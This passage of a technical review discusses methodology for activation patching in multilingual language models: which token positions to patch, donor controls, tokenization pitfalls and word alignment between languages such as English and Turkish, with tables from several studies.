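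In the third comparison, the relation moved without the output language in 41.7 per cent of the Spanish pairs, 56.9 per cent of the Turkish pairs and 61.7 per cent of the Russian pairs. The output language moved without the relation in less than 10 per cent of the pairs for each language. Fierro and colleagues conclude that in decoder-only models the relation reaches the last token first, followed by the output language and then the object. In mT5, the relation and the output language arrived at about the same layers. They suggest that mT5's decoder does not need to collect them in stages because it can read the same finished encoder output at every layer.

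These prompts end in ordinary text. When a model put an article or another filler word before the object, Fierro and colleagues added that word to the prompt. The last token could therefore be a verb in one language and an article in another. Patching the early layers of the decoder-only models lowered the probability of the right answer for most languages, while patching the middle layers did little harm and sometimes helped. They explain this by suggesting that the relation, which both prompts share in the second comparison, is already present by the middle layers. Differences between the prompts' last tokens may have added to the early losses, given what happened when Dumas and colleagues changed their template.

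For decoder-only models, the object must also come at the end of the sentence so that the model can predict it at the last prompt token, but many languages put the verb there. The table gives the number of candidate facts that meet this requirement and the number each model answered correctly. The last column is for mT5, which can fill a blank anywhere in the sentence and had between about 3,800 and 4,100 candidates in each of these languages.

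| Language | Candidates with the object last | XGLM correct | EuroLLM correct | mT5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,147 | 1,812 | 2,332 | 1,543 |
| Turkish | 2,278 | 418 | 799 | 1,058 |
| Korean | 1,444 | 116 | 308 | 630 |
| Japanese | 1,790 | 6 | 42 | 358 |
| Persian | 4,388 | 7 | 31 | 406 |

The rule about the object removed more than half of the Korean and Japanese candidates, even though Fierro and colleagues had relaxed another restriction to keep more of them. The Persian candidates passed this rule, but the models answered almost all of them incorrectly, and neither decoder-only model had Persian among its training languages. Both models had trained on Japanese, so their poor results there may partly reflect awkward prompts. The main analysis leaves out Japanese, Persian and Hebrew for both models, and Korean for XGLM. This leaves Turkish as the only verb-final language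 for XGLM, and the agreement across languages comes mostly from languages with sentence structures closer to English.

### Controls for the answer itself

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of where the object falls in the sentence, since the answer is a letter after "Answer:" in every language. Ravisankar, Han and colleagues used them with Llama 3.1 8B in *Can you map it to English?* (2025). They selected questions that the model answered correctly in English but not in another language, copied a vector from the English run into the run in the other language, and counted how many answers became correct. Their prompts end in a colon and a space, which are separate tokens, and they patched at each in turn.

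For 148 Italian reading-comprehension questions, patching the last token corrected few answers up to layer 15, many more from layer 16 on, and nearly all of them at the final layer. The final-layer result was inevitable because a vector copied after that layer completely determines the prediction. When the patch was applied to the colon, one token earlier, corrections jumped at layer 14 and fell away after layer 25. By then the last token has already received the relevant information from the colon, so patching the colon comes too late. The colon's mid-layer peak is easier to interpret than the last token's rise to the final layer, because corrections at the peak still depend on later layers of the Italian run.

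Copying an English vector into the Italian run might correct the answer only because the vector carries the correct letter, such as "B", rather than the meaning of the passage. Ravisankar and colleagues therefore also copied vectors from unrelated English questions with the same correct letter. At the colon in layer 14, vectors from the matching question corrected 68.9 per cent of the Italian answers, 41.2 percentage points more than vectors from unrelated questions. The letter alone could account for the remaining 28 points or so. Differences this large appeared only in a few middle layers.

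The control matters for any claim about sharing because the strongest effects occur in the last layers, where patching from an unrelated question works about as well. Without the control, those effects would look like the best evidence that the model can use English representations in Italian. The experiment also used only questions that the model failed in Italian. The corrections show that an English vector is enough to complete the Italian task, but the model may compute the answer differently when it succeeds in Italian without patching.

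### Four donors for the same position

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended these controls to translating whole sentences. For each sentence, they paired a direction in which the model translated well, such as Hindi to English, with one in which it translated badly, such as Kashmiri to English. They then patched the activation from the good run into the bad run. Each prompt contained five worked examples and ended with the name of the output language and a colon.

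They patched only while the model was producing the first token of the translation, so any lasting change in the output followed from one vector. The main model was Gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, and there were 22 pairs of translation directions. They compared four vectors, or donors:

| Donor | What goes into the bad run |
|---|---|
| Matched | the vector from the good run on the same sentence |
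| Shuffled | the vector from a good run on a different sentence |
| Mean | the average over all good runs, rescaled to normal length |
| Mean difference | the bad run's own vector, plus the good average minus the bad average |

Writing $\bar{h}$ for an average over sentences, the mean-difference donor changes the vector at the last token by addition and replaces nothing:

$$h^{(j)}_{n_T}(T) \leftarrow h^{(j)}_{n_T}(T) + \bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{good}} - \bar{h}^{(j)}_{\text{bad}}$$

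Only the matched donor comes from the sentence under test. If all four donors have the same effect, the effect can't depend on the content of that sentence.

In six of the pairs, the good direction was translation into English and the bad one was translation into another language. No donor had much effect up to layer 14. Qian and Scherrer scored each output's similarity to the English reference translation from 0 to 100, based on shared characters and words. Compared with the unpatched run, the matched donor raised this score by 8.0 points at layer 15 and 28.5 at layer 16, and the shuffled donor raised it by 7.8 and 28.5. The two averaged donors raised it by 31.8 and 29.4 points at layer 16. In each pair, between 68 and 94 per cent of the outputs were in English. They describe this as a default to English that doesn't depend on content.

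Effects of content appeared one layer later, at layer 17, in seven pairs where both directions had the same output language, so patching could not switch the language. The matched donor raised translation quality by 1.79 points, while the shuffled donor, which came from the wrong sentence, lowered it by 2.35. The gap between them was 4.14 points, up from 0.43 at layer 16. These effects are much smaller than the switch to English, but harm from the shuffled donor is expected if the vector has begun to carry content.

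They found the same layer using reading-comprehension questions that the model had answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. With matched donors, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With shuffled and mean donors, accuracy levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options.

This comparison doesn't separate the content of the passage from the answer letter, because the shuffled questions did not have to share the correct letter. If the vector at layer 17 carried only the chosen letter, the matched donor would supply the right one and a shuffled donor would be right about a quarter of the time, and the observed pattern is close to this. Shuffling among questions with the same answer, as Ravisankar and colleagues did, would separate the two. The translation results don't have this weakness, although the patch may mainly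 supply a good first word there too.

The final choice of a language other than English came later, at about layer 24. The evidence for this is weaker because the patch often failed. Up to 44 per cent of outputs switched language when the two output languages used different scripts, such as Khmer and Chinese. At most 12 per cent switched between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8 per cent between Ukrainian and Russian. Qian and Scherrer also used the logit lens, which supports the late layer, to convert the last-token vector of unpatched runs into token probabilities at each layer. For translations from English to Russian, Cyrillic tokens stayed at or below 10 per cent up to layer 23, reached 38 per cent at layer 24 and ended at 97 per cent.

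Two other models showed the same order at different depths:

| Model | Switch to English | Content | Final language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are less distinct in Llama because the switch to English built up over several layers, and the matched donor was already slightly better than the shuffled one when the switch was complete.

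Qian and Scherrer also tried patching the tokens of the sentence to be translated. This had no effect on the probability of the reference translation, and they patched only the last token from then on. But they tried it only with pairs that shared the input sentence, such as English to Nynorsk and English to Swedish, so copying vectors between the two runs could hardly supply any missing content. The null result suggests that the choice of output language doesn't pass through the sentence's tokens, but it doesn't show that those tokens are unimportant for content. Testing that would require pairs with different input languages. Their sentences have different numbers of tokens, so the test would also need a position mapping.

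### Whether language or content comes first

Fierro and colleagues say their order differs from the one in word translation, and Dumas and colleagues call the two orders opposite. A later study, *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026), uses prompts that stop mid-translation, such as "J'ai vu la" in French and "Ik zag de" in Dutch, both meaning "I saw the". French continues with the noun and Dutch with the adjective, so the next word also shows which word order the model is following.

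| Study | Task | Order of arrival at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Dumas and colleagues | translating words | output language, answer |
| *Separating Syntax from Language* | translating short sentences | word order, output language, content |
| Fierro and colleagues | recalling facts | relation, output language, answer |
| Qian and Scherrer | translating sentences | default to English, content, final language |

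The first and third rows mostly agree if "content" means the same thing in both. In each, the output language arrives before the answer. Fierro and colleagues add that the relation arrives even earlier. The word-translation experiment could not have detected this because its source and target prompts shared the relation "is a translation of". Some evidence suggests that a model also keeps that relation separate from the output language when translating. *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) extracts a vector for translating from English into one language, and adding it to a run also improves the rank of the correct word in other output languages.

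The table also uses "language" in two senses. Qian and Scherrer found that the switch came early when the source prompt asked for English or another well-resourced language in Latin script, and late for most other languages. The source prompts of Dumas and colleagues asked for Italian and their target prompts for Chinese, so their experiment belongs with the early group. Swapping the two languages, so that the source prompts ask for Chinese, would test whether "language first" holds only for languages like Italian.

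Task and prompt format probably explain part of what remains. A translation prompt names the output language just before the last token, while a factual prompt leaves the model to infer it from the language of the text. Two studies of tasks without such a label found that models determine the content of the answer before its language. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) applied the logit lens to factual recall and found that models first extract the object in a space shared between languages and then move to the language of the answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. When the direction of an English noun was added at layer 26 of a German, French or Chinese run, the model named that noun in the language of the question in 74.6 per cent of cases and in English in 4.6 per cent. When the direction was added after the attention heads that set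 the language, the English word appeared in 69.2 per cent.

The label can't be the whole explanation, because Qian and Scherrer's prompts had one and the final language still came late. The type of intervention also matters. Last-token patching replaces the entire vector. If that vector holds an instruction to answer in Italian and an answer that belongs to no language, the patched run outputs "libro", just as it would if the vector held the Italian word. The method can therefore show when the instruction and the answer arrive, but not when they are combined. Adding a single noun leaves the target's own language signal in place and makes the combining step visible. The instruction could arrive first, the answer second and the Italian word last, and studies of different steps would then report different orders for the same computation.

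All four studies in the table patched the last prompt token, so the position doesn't explain their dispute. It does limit their evidence about the order in which the model computes information. They count a piece of information as present only once it has reached that token, but the model may have computed it several layers earlier elsewhere in the prompt.

### Why agreement at this position does not extend to earlier word processing

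Much of a model's processing of a word happens at the word's own tokens. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) blocked the last token's attention to the subject and to the relation, one layer at a time. In English and in the other languages, this impaired factual recall mainly between layers 10 and 20. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) patched single positions in English sentences and found that patching was effective at the subject in early layers and at the final token in late layers. Patching the last token at layer 5 therefore does not change how the model processes "France" or "Fransa".

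Agreement at the last token is evidence that two languages share a way of reading out the answer, but not that they share the earlier computation. Suppose a model combines "Fran" and "sa" using attention heads that it never uses for English, identifies the country using other heads specific to that language, and then passes the result to the last token in the same form as for "France". Last-token patching would work well between the two languages, and it would work equally well if the model used the same heads for both from the start. For a researcher interested in the whole computation, the method can therefore make the languages look more alike than they are.

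The shape of the curves adds to this impression. They tend to be flat in the early layers, where the last token holds little apart from its role in the template, and to rise in the late layers, where it holds the answer. Two languages can match in both regions even if they differ in between. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to study questions that require two facts, such as the capital of a person's country. They patched the colon after "Answer" in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish versions. For the feed-forward blocks, the effects stayed near zero in the early layers and climbed steeply after about layer 60, with almost the same curve for every pair of languages. Kim and colleagues connect this with the view that these blocks store facts independently of language. The similarity only weakly supports that view, because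 changes this close to the output could be expected to produce such a curve anyway.

The curves for attention differed more between language pairs. Kim and colleagues then ranked individual heads by their importance for the task and found one group that was important in all five languages and further groups for single languages. On average, two of the language-specific groups shared only 1.7 per cent of their combined heads in Llama and 5.7 per cent in Qwen. Part of this separation comes from the method, because they removed the common group before forming the others. However, the prompts kept the names of people and places in English in every language, which removed a likely source of differences. Even so, the feed-forward curves at the last token were similar across languages while other parts of the same models differed clearly.

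Failures at the last token are equally limited as evidence. In Qian and Scherrer's experiment, the vectors for Nynorsk and Swedish differed clearly and consistently at layer 24, but replacing one with the other rarely changed the output language. The signal that determines the language may be at other token positions, or several layers may have to change together. A researcher who patched only the last token might conclude that the model handles the two output languages separately, when the patch had missed the positions or layers that determine the output language.

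## Patching at the last token of the corresponding word

To compare how a model processes "France" and "Fransa", a researcher has to patch at the words themselves. With "Fransa" split into "Fran" and "sa" as before, the single vector from "France" could be copied to either token. Researchers usually choose the last token of the word, "sa". Because attention is causal, the activation at "Fran" can't depend on whether the word continues as "Fransa" or "Fransız" ("French"). "sa" is the first token where the activation can depend on the whole name.

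Patching at a word's last token assumes that the model gathers the word's meaning there and that later tokens get it from that position.

### How models assemble words at the last token

In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) found signs of this assembly in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to identify the token at a position and the tokens just before it from the vector at that position. The probes' accuracy fell sharply in the early layers at the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", or of a split word such as "n" + "ort" + "he" + "astern", but not at other tokens. The researchers suggest that the model overwrites the individual tokens with a representation of the whole word. The evidence is indirect, because the drop in accuracy doesn't show what replaced the token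 information.

*From Tokens to Words* used a classifier to tell real English words from nonwords made by shuffling subwords. The classifier was up to 89 per cent accurate when it saw only the last token's vector in Llama 2 7B, but reached only 61 per cent with the second-to-last token of longer words. In another test, the last token's vector replaced a word in a prompt asking the model to repeat that word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote the complete word in 64 per cent of cases.

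For 22.6 per cent of the split words, no layer's vector worked. Either the model never fully assembles these words at the last token, or it does and the repetition prompt fails to recover them. In the first case, patching the last token transfers only part of the word. The problem may be worse in languages with less training data, but the experiment covered only English.

Translation also seems to depend on a word's last token. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) describes attention heads that copy whole words and learn to attend to the ends of multi-token words. These heads are responsible for word-level translation, while a separate group copies text token by token. With the token-copying heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. If the word-copying heads read from a word's last token, replacing the vector there should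 change the translation.

In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) used Gemma 2 9B to patch the vector at the last token of Hindi words into prompts that translate from Malayalam to Italian. They tested the Hindi words both in their own script and in Latin letters. The probability of the word's Italian translation followed almost the same curve over layers in both cases, and averages over several Indian languages showed the same pattern. The tokenizer receives quite different text in the two scripts, so the vector at the end of the word seems to depend little on how the word was spelled. The comparison can't show whether two languages share a representation, because only the script changes.

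### Changing the word without changing the output language

Dumas and colleagues got "book" to come out in Chinese only when they patched at the word to be translated. With "Buch" (German for "book") and "citron" (French for "lemon") as examples, this second experiment on Llama 2 7B works like this:

1. The source prompt asks for "Buch" in Italian. The researchers cut it off right after "Buch", so the last word token is also the last token of the prompt. Under causal attention, the cut doesn't change this token's vector.
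2. They run this prompt and store the vector at its last token after every layer.
3. The target prompt asks for "citron" in Chinese. They find the last token of "citron" in it.
4. They run the target prompt and replace the vector at that token in layer $j$ and in every later layer, each time with the source vector from the same layer. They then read off the prediction at the last prompt token.

With $\rho_S$ and $\rho_T$ for the positions of the two last word tokens and $L$ for the last layer, the intervention is

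$$h_{\rho_T}^{(k)}(T) = h_{\rho_S}^{(k)}(S) \quad \text{for } k = j, j+1, \dots, L$$

They patched all the later layers because information about the word seemed to reach the last prompt token over several layers, roughly 16 to 20. Repeating the patch also keeps the copied vector intact. If they patched only one layer, each later layer would add information computed from the target prompt, including the earlier subwords of "citron".

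When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a very high probability. When it started later, the model output the Chinese word for "lemon". By then the last prompt token's representation already contained the relevant information from "citron", so changing the word had no effect.

The flat stretch from layer 0 to layer 15 doesn't show that German and French words have interchangeable vectors in the early layers. A patch that starts at layer 0 also replaces the vectors at layer 15 and above, so the middle-layer vectors may account for the whole effect. Testing early word processing would require patching only a band of early layers, such as 0 to 5, and letting the rest of the run proceed normally.

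### The argument from averaging

The result fits two accounts of how the model translates. The model may represent the concept separately from the language and need only one way of expressing concepts in each output language. Or it may represent "Buch" as a specifically German item and have a separate procedure for translating German into Chinese. The patch would also work in the second case, because the copied German item would trigger the German-to-Chinese procedure.

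To decide between them, Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for one concept over five source prompts. The input languages were German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the output languages were Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. Suppose that the vector for a concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is the sum of a concept part $z_C$ and a language part $z_\ell$. The average is then

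$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left(z_C + z_{\ell_m}\right) = z_C + \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} z_{\ell_m}$$

Averaging preserves the concept part at full strength. If the five vectors were unrelated, their average would be a mixture that no translation procedure could use, and the right answer should become less likely.

The correct translation became more likely when the patched vectors were averaged across languages. Averaging over different prompts with the same two languages did not have this effect, so the gain came from mixing languages. Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 7B, Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B also improved with averaging across languages. Dumas and colleagues also put averaged vectors into prompts that ask for a dictionary definition. The definitions were about as good as those the model wrote when given the word directly, or slightly better.

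This is good evidence for a common component, but a less strict equation would also fit the data. The vectors could also contain parts specific to one concept in one language, as long as the common component is strong enough to survive the averaging. The design also makes success more likely, because Chinese is both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so a fifth of the average comes from the word the model is supposed to produce.

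### Why a patched translation can beat an unpatched one

*When Meanings Meet* removes that overlap. It uses the same method on 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM-1.7B (versions saved during training), with 256 pairs of nouns covering 398 concepts. For example, when the target prompt goes from French to English, the average comes from 42 language pairs that include neither French nor English, such as Finnish to Polish. Patching started at layer 10. In preliminary tests, it worked up to about layer 14.

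For most target pairs, and from early in training, the patched model produced the source word at least as often as the unpatched model did when asked to translate that word directly. The shared component therefore doesn't depend on including the output language in the average.

Native speakers then checked the outputs by hand and found that some of the gains came from changes in the model's behaviour. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The unpatched model translated it as "avocado", while the patched model gave "attorney", the answer in the test set. Most other languages have different words for the two meanings, so averaging across languages leaves only the shared meaning. Similarly, the unpatched model copied French "tour" into English, while the patched model wrote "tower".

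These cases are still evidence of sharing, because the model has to use an average from other languages. But the size of the gain depends partly on how ambiguous the French word was. The same may be true of the gain that Dumas and colleagues found, since averaging over prompts in a single language would leave the ambiguity in place. Measuring sharing by the improvement over the unpatched model would therefore overstate how much is shared.

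Exact scoring has the opposite bias. Wrong answers were more often related to the right one ("dress" for "skirt") than completely wrong, so a patch that moved most of a word's meaning could still count as a failure.

### Patching a country's name in a factual prompt

When a prompt tests a fact, the word is part of a sentence, and other words can come between it and the answer. Zhou and colleagues patched at the last token of country names in such prompts, rotating the English vectors and inserting them into single-language models for other languages. They paired each of 30 countries with the other 29, which gives 870 combinations per target language. To find the last subword of the country name, they searched for a marker word in each language and took the token just before it.

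Like Dumas and colleagues, they patched every layer from a starting layer to the last. In their preliminary test, patching the last prompt token in a single layer barely changed the probability of the new answer, even within one model. They attribute the improvement to the longer range of layers and the new position, but they changed both at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

| Vector written at the country's last token | Combinations in which the new capital became more likely |
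|---|---|
| From the target model itself, in the same language | 76 to 98 per cent |
| From the English model, rotated | 66 to 85 per cent |
| Random, with the English model's mean and covariance | About 50 per cent |
| From the English model, not rotated | Below 50 per cent |

The same-language row is a useful control for the position mapping. It uses the same position in the same target prompt, so if the last token is a poor place to insert a country, both rows score lower. The gap between the two rows is therefore a better measure of the difference between languages than the 66 per cent alone.

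The percentages are somewhat generous because they count any rise in the probability of the new capital, even if the old one remains more likely, and because they use the best of eight starting layers for each target language. With the start fixed at layer 2, the English-to-German figure was 79.7 per cent instead of 85.

That fixed setting also covered other relations between English and German, some with much longer names. The same-language figure was 97.6 per cent for countries' capitals, 76.7 per cent for landmarks' cities and 54.5 per cent for works' authors. Titles such as "Die Zauberflöte" run over several words, and their last tokens may hold less of the name. The models are small, though, and may have learned fewer authors than capitals.

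Differences in word order can make patching overstate how much of the factual recall the languages share. In "The capital of France is", the question comes before the country, so the vector at "France" can already contain the answer "Paris" in later layers. The Japanese and Chinese prompts start with the country. If the patched English vector contains "Paris", the Japanese run may only have to pass the answer on, without looking up a capital from a shared representation of France. With a source prompt such as "France's capital is", the country's vector could not depend on the question, because the question comes later.

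### Reading a Japanese word out in English

Wang, Vawda and colleagues (2026), in *Translated Summary Conditioning for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, used last-word-token patching to compare ways of training a model. They trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on English and one other language. For some models, they put a one-sentence summary in the other language before each English document. For others, they included the same summaries as separate documents or left them out.

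Their source prompt asks the model to copy a word, such as the Japanese word for "cat". The target prompt asks it to translate another Japanese word, "region", into English. They replaced the vector at that word's last token at every layer from $j$ to the last of the 24, and counted how often the model wrote "cat". The table gives the percentages for 768 prompt pairs per direction, averaged over starting layers 0 to 14.

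| Direction | No summaries | Separate summaries | Summaries in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese to English | 39.8 | 37.2 | 58.8 |
| English to Japanese | 18.6 | 24.7 | 31.4 |
| Hindi to English | 52.7 | 45.6 | 52.3 |
| English to Hindi | 36.3 | 24.1 | 46.4 |
| Bengali to English | 37.3 | 29.7 | 46.1 |
| English to Bengali | 5.4 | 1.3 | 15.4 |

Putting the summaries in front of the documents raised the rate in five of six directions compared with no summaries, and in all six compared with separate summaries. Wang and colleagues interpret this as stronger alignment of concepts between the two languages. The design supports a narrower claim than the earlier experiments do, because both prompts have the same input language. A Japanese vector replaces another, and only the output is in English. The result shows that the model can express the copied word in English, which a model that translates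 better would do more often anyway, but it doesn't show that a Japanese word's vector could replace an English word's.

Their example is a hard case for the last-token rule. The tokenizer has no entry for the second character of the Japanese word for "region", so it splits that character into three one-byte tokens, and the word's last token represents only the character's final byte. Patching at that token still changed the answer from "region" to "cat".

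Tokenization can lower the rates for Bengali without any difference in meaning. Most Bengali letters start with the same two bytes, which together form a single token. Because the researchers excluded pairs of words with the same first token, only 6.8 per cent of possible Bengali pairs qualified, compared with 97.0 per cent for Japanese. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the patched Bengali answers also reached the ten-token limit before the model had closed the quotation. The low English-to-Bengali rates therefore probably understate what the models share across languages.

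### What the earlier subwords still contribute

Patching only at a word's last token leaves the vectors at its earlier tokens unchanged. Suppose a researcher copies the vector of "France" into a Turkish prompt about Germany, and the tokenizer splits "Almanya" (Germany) into "Al", "man" and "ya". The patch replaces only the vector at "ya", so later tokens can still attend to "Al" and "man".

Invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the last prompt token gives the three subwords the attention weights below, and that each subword's vector pushes the answer towards a capital with the strength shown:

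| Token | Attention weight | Before patching | After patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| man | 0.3 | 0.5 for Berlin | 0.5 for Berlin |
| ya | 0.4 | 1 for Berlin | 1 for Paris |

Attention adds up the vectors in proportion to their weights. Before patching, Berlin receives 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55. After patching, Paris receives 0.4 and Berlin still receives 0.15, so Paris leads by 0.25. If the country were a single token with a weight of 0.8, the same patch would give Paris a lead of 0.8. The copied vector is equally usable in both cases, but the effect in the split word is less than a third as large. (In a real run the weights would change too, because the model computes them partly from the vector that the patch replaces.)

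The patch can also fail completely. "Alman" is Turkish for "German", so the model may identify the country at "man", before the name is complete. Feucht and colleagues similarly note in their study of erasure that a model may already predict the English name "Eiffel Tower" after "The", "E" and "iff". If "man" pushes towards Berlin at full strength with a weight of 0.4, and the patched "ya" has a weight of 0.3, Berlin stays ahead by 0.1. A researcher who saw this might conclude that the model represents countries differently in Turkish and English.

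One control in *When Meanings Meet* hints that something like this happens. The source and target prompts used the same two languages, and the source prompt was identical to the one in the unpatched comparison. If the last word token carried everything the model needs, copying its activation should have preserved accuracy. Accuracy was comparable or lower, especially for languages with less training data. The paper suggests that the patch does not entirely overwrite information from the target prompt. Leftover subwords would explain this, as would information that later tokens had already received from the old word below layer 10, where patching began.

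Leftover subwords usually make sharing look lower than it is, especially in languages whose words the tokenizer splits more often. They can make it look higher when the two words mean the same thing. If the researcher copies the vector for "France" into "Fransa" and checks that the model still answers "Paris", the untouched "Fran" may be enough to keep the answer right, even if the copied vector is useless. Using two different countries avoids this, because the leftover subwords then make the new answer less likely. Single-token target words have no leftover subwords, but using only such words introduces selection problems.

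Patching in the reverse direction, from a split word to an unsplit one, can be difficult in early layers. Busigin and Pinter found that models take several layers to assemble a split word, so the vector at "sa" in layer 1 may not represent France yet. Copying it over the vector for an unsplit "France" in that layer alone would probably fail, even if the two vectors become interchangeable a few layers later.

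### Case endings and quotation marks

Translation experiments mostly use dictionary forms, so the last token of the word is also the last token of its stem. In the Turkish phrase "Almanya'nın başkenti" ("the capital of Germany"), the name ends at "ya", but the written word ends at the genitive ending "nın". A program that takes the last token before a space will therefore select "nın".

Patching at "nın" leaves every token of "Almanya" in place. It also replaces the vector for the ending that connects Germany to its capital with one from an English name, which has no such ending. Both effects make the patch less likely to work, so this choice understates how much the two languages share. Patching at "ya" is better, but the later token "nın" may already contain information about Germany that it took from "ya" in layers below the first patched layer. Starting the patch in the lowest layers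 prevents most of this.

Endings can also make representations look more similar than they are. If both languages mark the genitive with a suffix and the researcher patches the activation at one suffix into the other, the output may hardly change, because both vectors serve the same grammatical function and the country's name is still in the prompt. Treating this as evidence that the model represents countries alike in both languages would overstate how much the two share.

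Some words have no token that ends where the stem does. "Ülkenin" ("the country's") consists of "ülke" and "nin", but a tokenizer might split it into "ülk" and "enin". The researcher then has to patch at the token that contains the ending or leave the word out.

Quotation marks cause similar trouble in translation prompts. Some vocabularies have tokens that join a quotation mark to adjacent letters, so a tokenizer that keeps "Buch" whole after a space may split the quoted word into a quotation mark joined to "B", then "uch". A program that searches for the usual "Buch" token will miss the word. If the closing mark merges with the last letters, the target's last word token includes the mark, while a source prompt cut off before the mark ends in letters alone. This mismatch could weaken the patch's effect and make the languages appear to share less than they do.

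If the program picks a separate closing quotation mark by mistake, the error can be in the opposite direction. The mark belongs to the shared template, so copying its activations in only the early layers would do little damage regardless of what the languages share, just as at the last prompt token. Many tokenizers can report which characters each token covers, so the researcher can select the token that contains the last letter of the stem, and print the selected tokens for a few prompts in each language before running the experiment.

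## Matching words across sentences with different word order

Patching at the last token of a country's name requires one pair of positions. Patching every word of a sentence, or comparing the maps of two languages column by column, requires a pair for each word. Between English and Turkish, these pairs cross because the word order differs. Researchers can get the pairs from a word alignment, which records which words in a sentence correspond to which words in its translation.

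### From two sentences to pairs of tokens

The researcher first divides both sentences into words. In English and Turkish, spaces mark most word boundaries. Chinese and Japanese require a segmentation program, and different programs define words differently. Japanese フランス語 ("French", the language) consists of the name for France and a character meaning "language", and one program may keep it whole while another splits it. Because Chinese and Japanese don't put spaces between words, a tokenizer can also join the end of one word and the start of the next in a single token. The researcher must assign such a token to one of the two words or drop it.

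Next, the program assigns each token to the word whose characters it covers. In the Turkish prompt, "Fransa'nın" covers characters 1 to 10 and "başkenti" covers 12 to 19. With the split used so far, "nın" covers characters 8 to 10, so it belongs to the first word. Many tokenizers attach a space to the token after it, so "baş" may cover 11 to 14. The program should therefore check for overlap rather than identical boundaries.

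The third step, alignment, assumes that the two sentences are translations of each other, but the prompts in a patching experiment often name different countries. In that case the researcher can align "Almanya'nın başkenti" with its own translation, "The capital of Germany is", and then match "Germany" to "France", which fills the same slot in the English template.

Some words will have no counterpart, and others will have several. For the France prompts, an alignment of stems and endings looks like this:

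| English word | Turkish counterpart | Tokens to pair |
|---|---|---|
| The | none | none |
| capital | the stem "başkent" | capital, kent |
| of | the ending "nın", and partly "i" | of, nın |
| France | the stem "Fransa" | France, sa |
| is | none | none |

Aligning whole written words instead matches both "of" and "France" to "Fransa'nın", so the researcher has to choose one of their vectors or average the two. The vector from "capital" would go to "i", the last token of "başkenti", but "i" is also the last token of the prompt, which corresponds to "is" in English. To avoid this conflict, the researcher can pair "capital" with the end of the stem, "kent", and use a separate rule to pair "i" with "is".

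Guidelines for human aligners usually link every word to a word in the other sentence. *TAMS* (2024) aligns English with Tsez, a language of the Caucasus that marks case on its nouns. Its rules link an English preposition to the word with the equivalent case marker, and an extra word such as "the" to the head of the corresponding phrase. In the France prompts, these rules would link "The" to "başkenti". That link is harmless in a dictionary or a translation memory, but in a patching experiment it would overwrite a noun's vector with an article's, so it is safer to leave words like "The" unpatched.

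### How aligners find the pairs

Hand alignment is practical for templates. If all the prompts in a language differ only in the country's name, one alignment per pair of languages covers them all. Free text is harder, partly because word order varies within a language. *Parsing Turkish with the Lexical Functional Grammar Formalism* cites figures for adult Turkish speech in which 48 per cent of sentences have subject-object-verb order and 25 per cent have subject-verb-object order, as in English.

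Statistical aligners such as Giza++ and eflomal learn which words tend to appear together in translated sentence pairs, using a large collection of such pairs. Turkish is difficult for them because a single stem appears with many combinations of endings, each rare. In *Word Alignment for English-Turkish Language Pair* (Çakmak, Acar and Eryiğit, 2012), splitting Turkish words into stems and suffixes before running Giza++ reduced the error rate by 40 per cent compared with using whole words.

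Newer aligners compare vectors. Jalili Sabet, Dufter and colleagues (2020), in *SimAlign*, ran both sentences through a multilingual model and calculated the similarity of every word in one to every word in the other. Invented values for the France prompts might be:

| | Fransa'nın | başkenti |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| capital | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| of | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| France | 0.86 | 0.45 |
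| is | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The simplest rule, Argmax, links two words if each is the other's best match. The best match for "France" is "Fransa'nın" (0.86), and the highest value in that column is also for "France", so Argmax links them. It links "capital" and "başkenti" for the same reason. "Of" is closest to "Fransa'nın", but "Fransa'nın" is closer to "France", so "of" gets no link.

A second rule, Itermax, repeats the search. It sets the similarity to zero where both words already have a link and multiplies it by a discount, say 0.9, where only one does. In the second round, "of" joins "Fransa'nın" with a similarity of 0.495, and "The" joins "başkenti" with 0.342. A third round would also link "is" to "başkenti" because nothing else is left. To prevent such links, SimAlign can drop a word whose similarities are spread almost evenly over the words of the other sentence.

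Jalili Sabet and colleagues also compared subwords directly, and then counted two words as aligned if any of their subwords were. Converting to word links loses detail that is useful for patching. The subword links might pair "of" with "nın" and "France" with "sa", while the word links only pair both English words with "Fransa'nın".

### Error rates for distant languages

The usual measure is the alignment error rate. Human annotators mark some links as sure and others as merely possible. With $A$ for the aligner's links, $G$ for the sure links and $G^+$ for the sure and possible links together,

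$$\text{AER} = 1 - \frac{|A \cap G| + |A \cap G^+|}{|A| + |G|}$$

Suppose the annotators mark the links for "France" and "capital" as sure and those for "of" and "The" as possible. The two Argmax links score 0, which is perfect. The five links after three rounds of Itermax score 1 − (2 + 4)/(5 + 2), or about 0.14, because the link for "is" is false.

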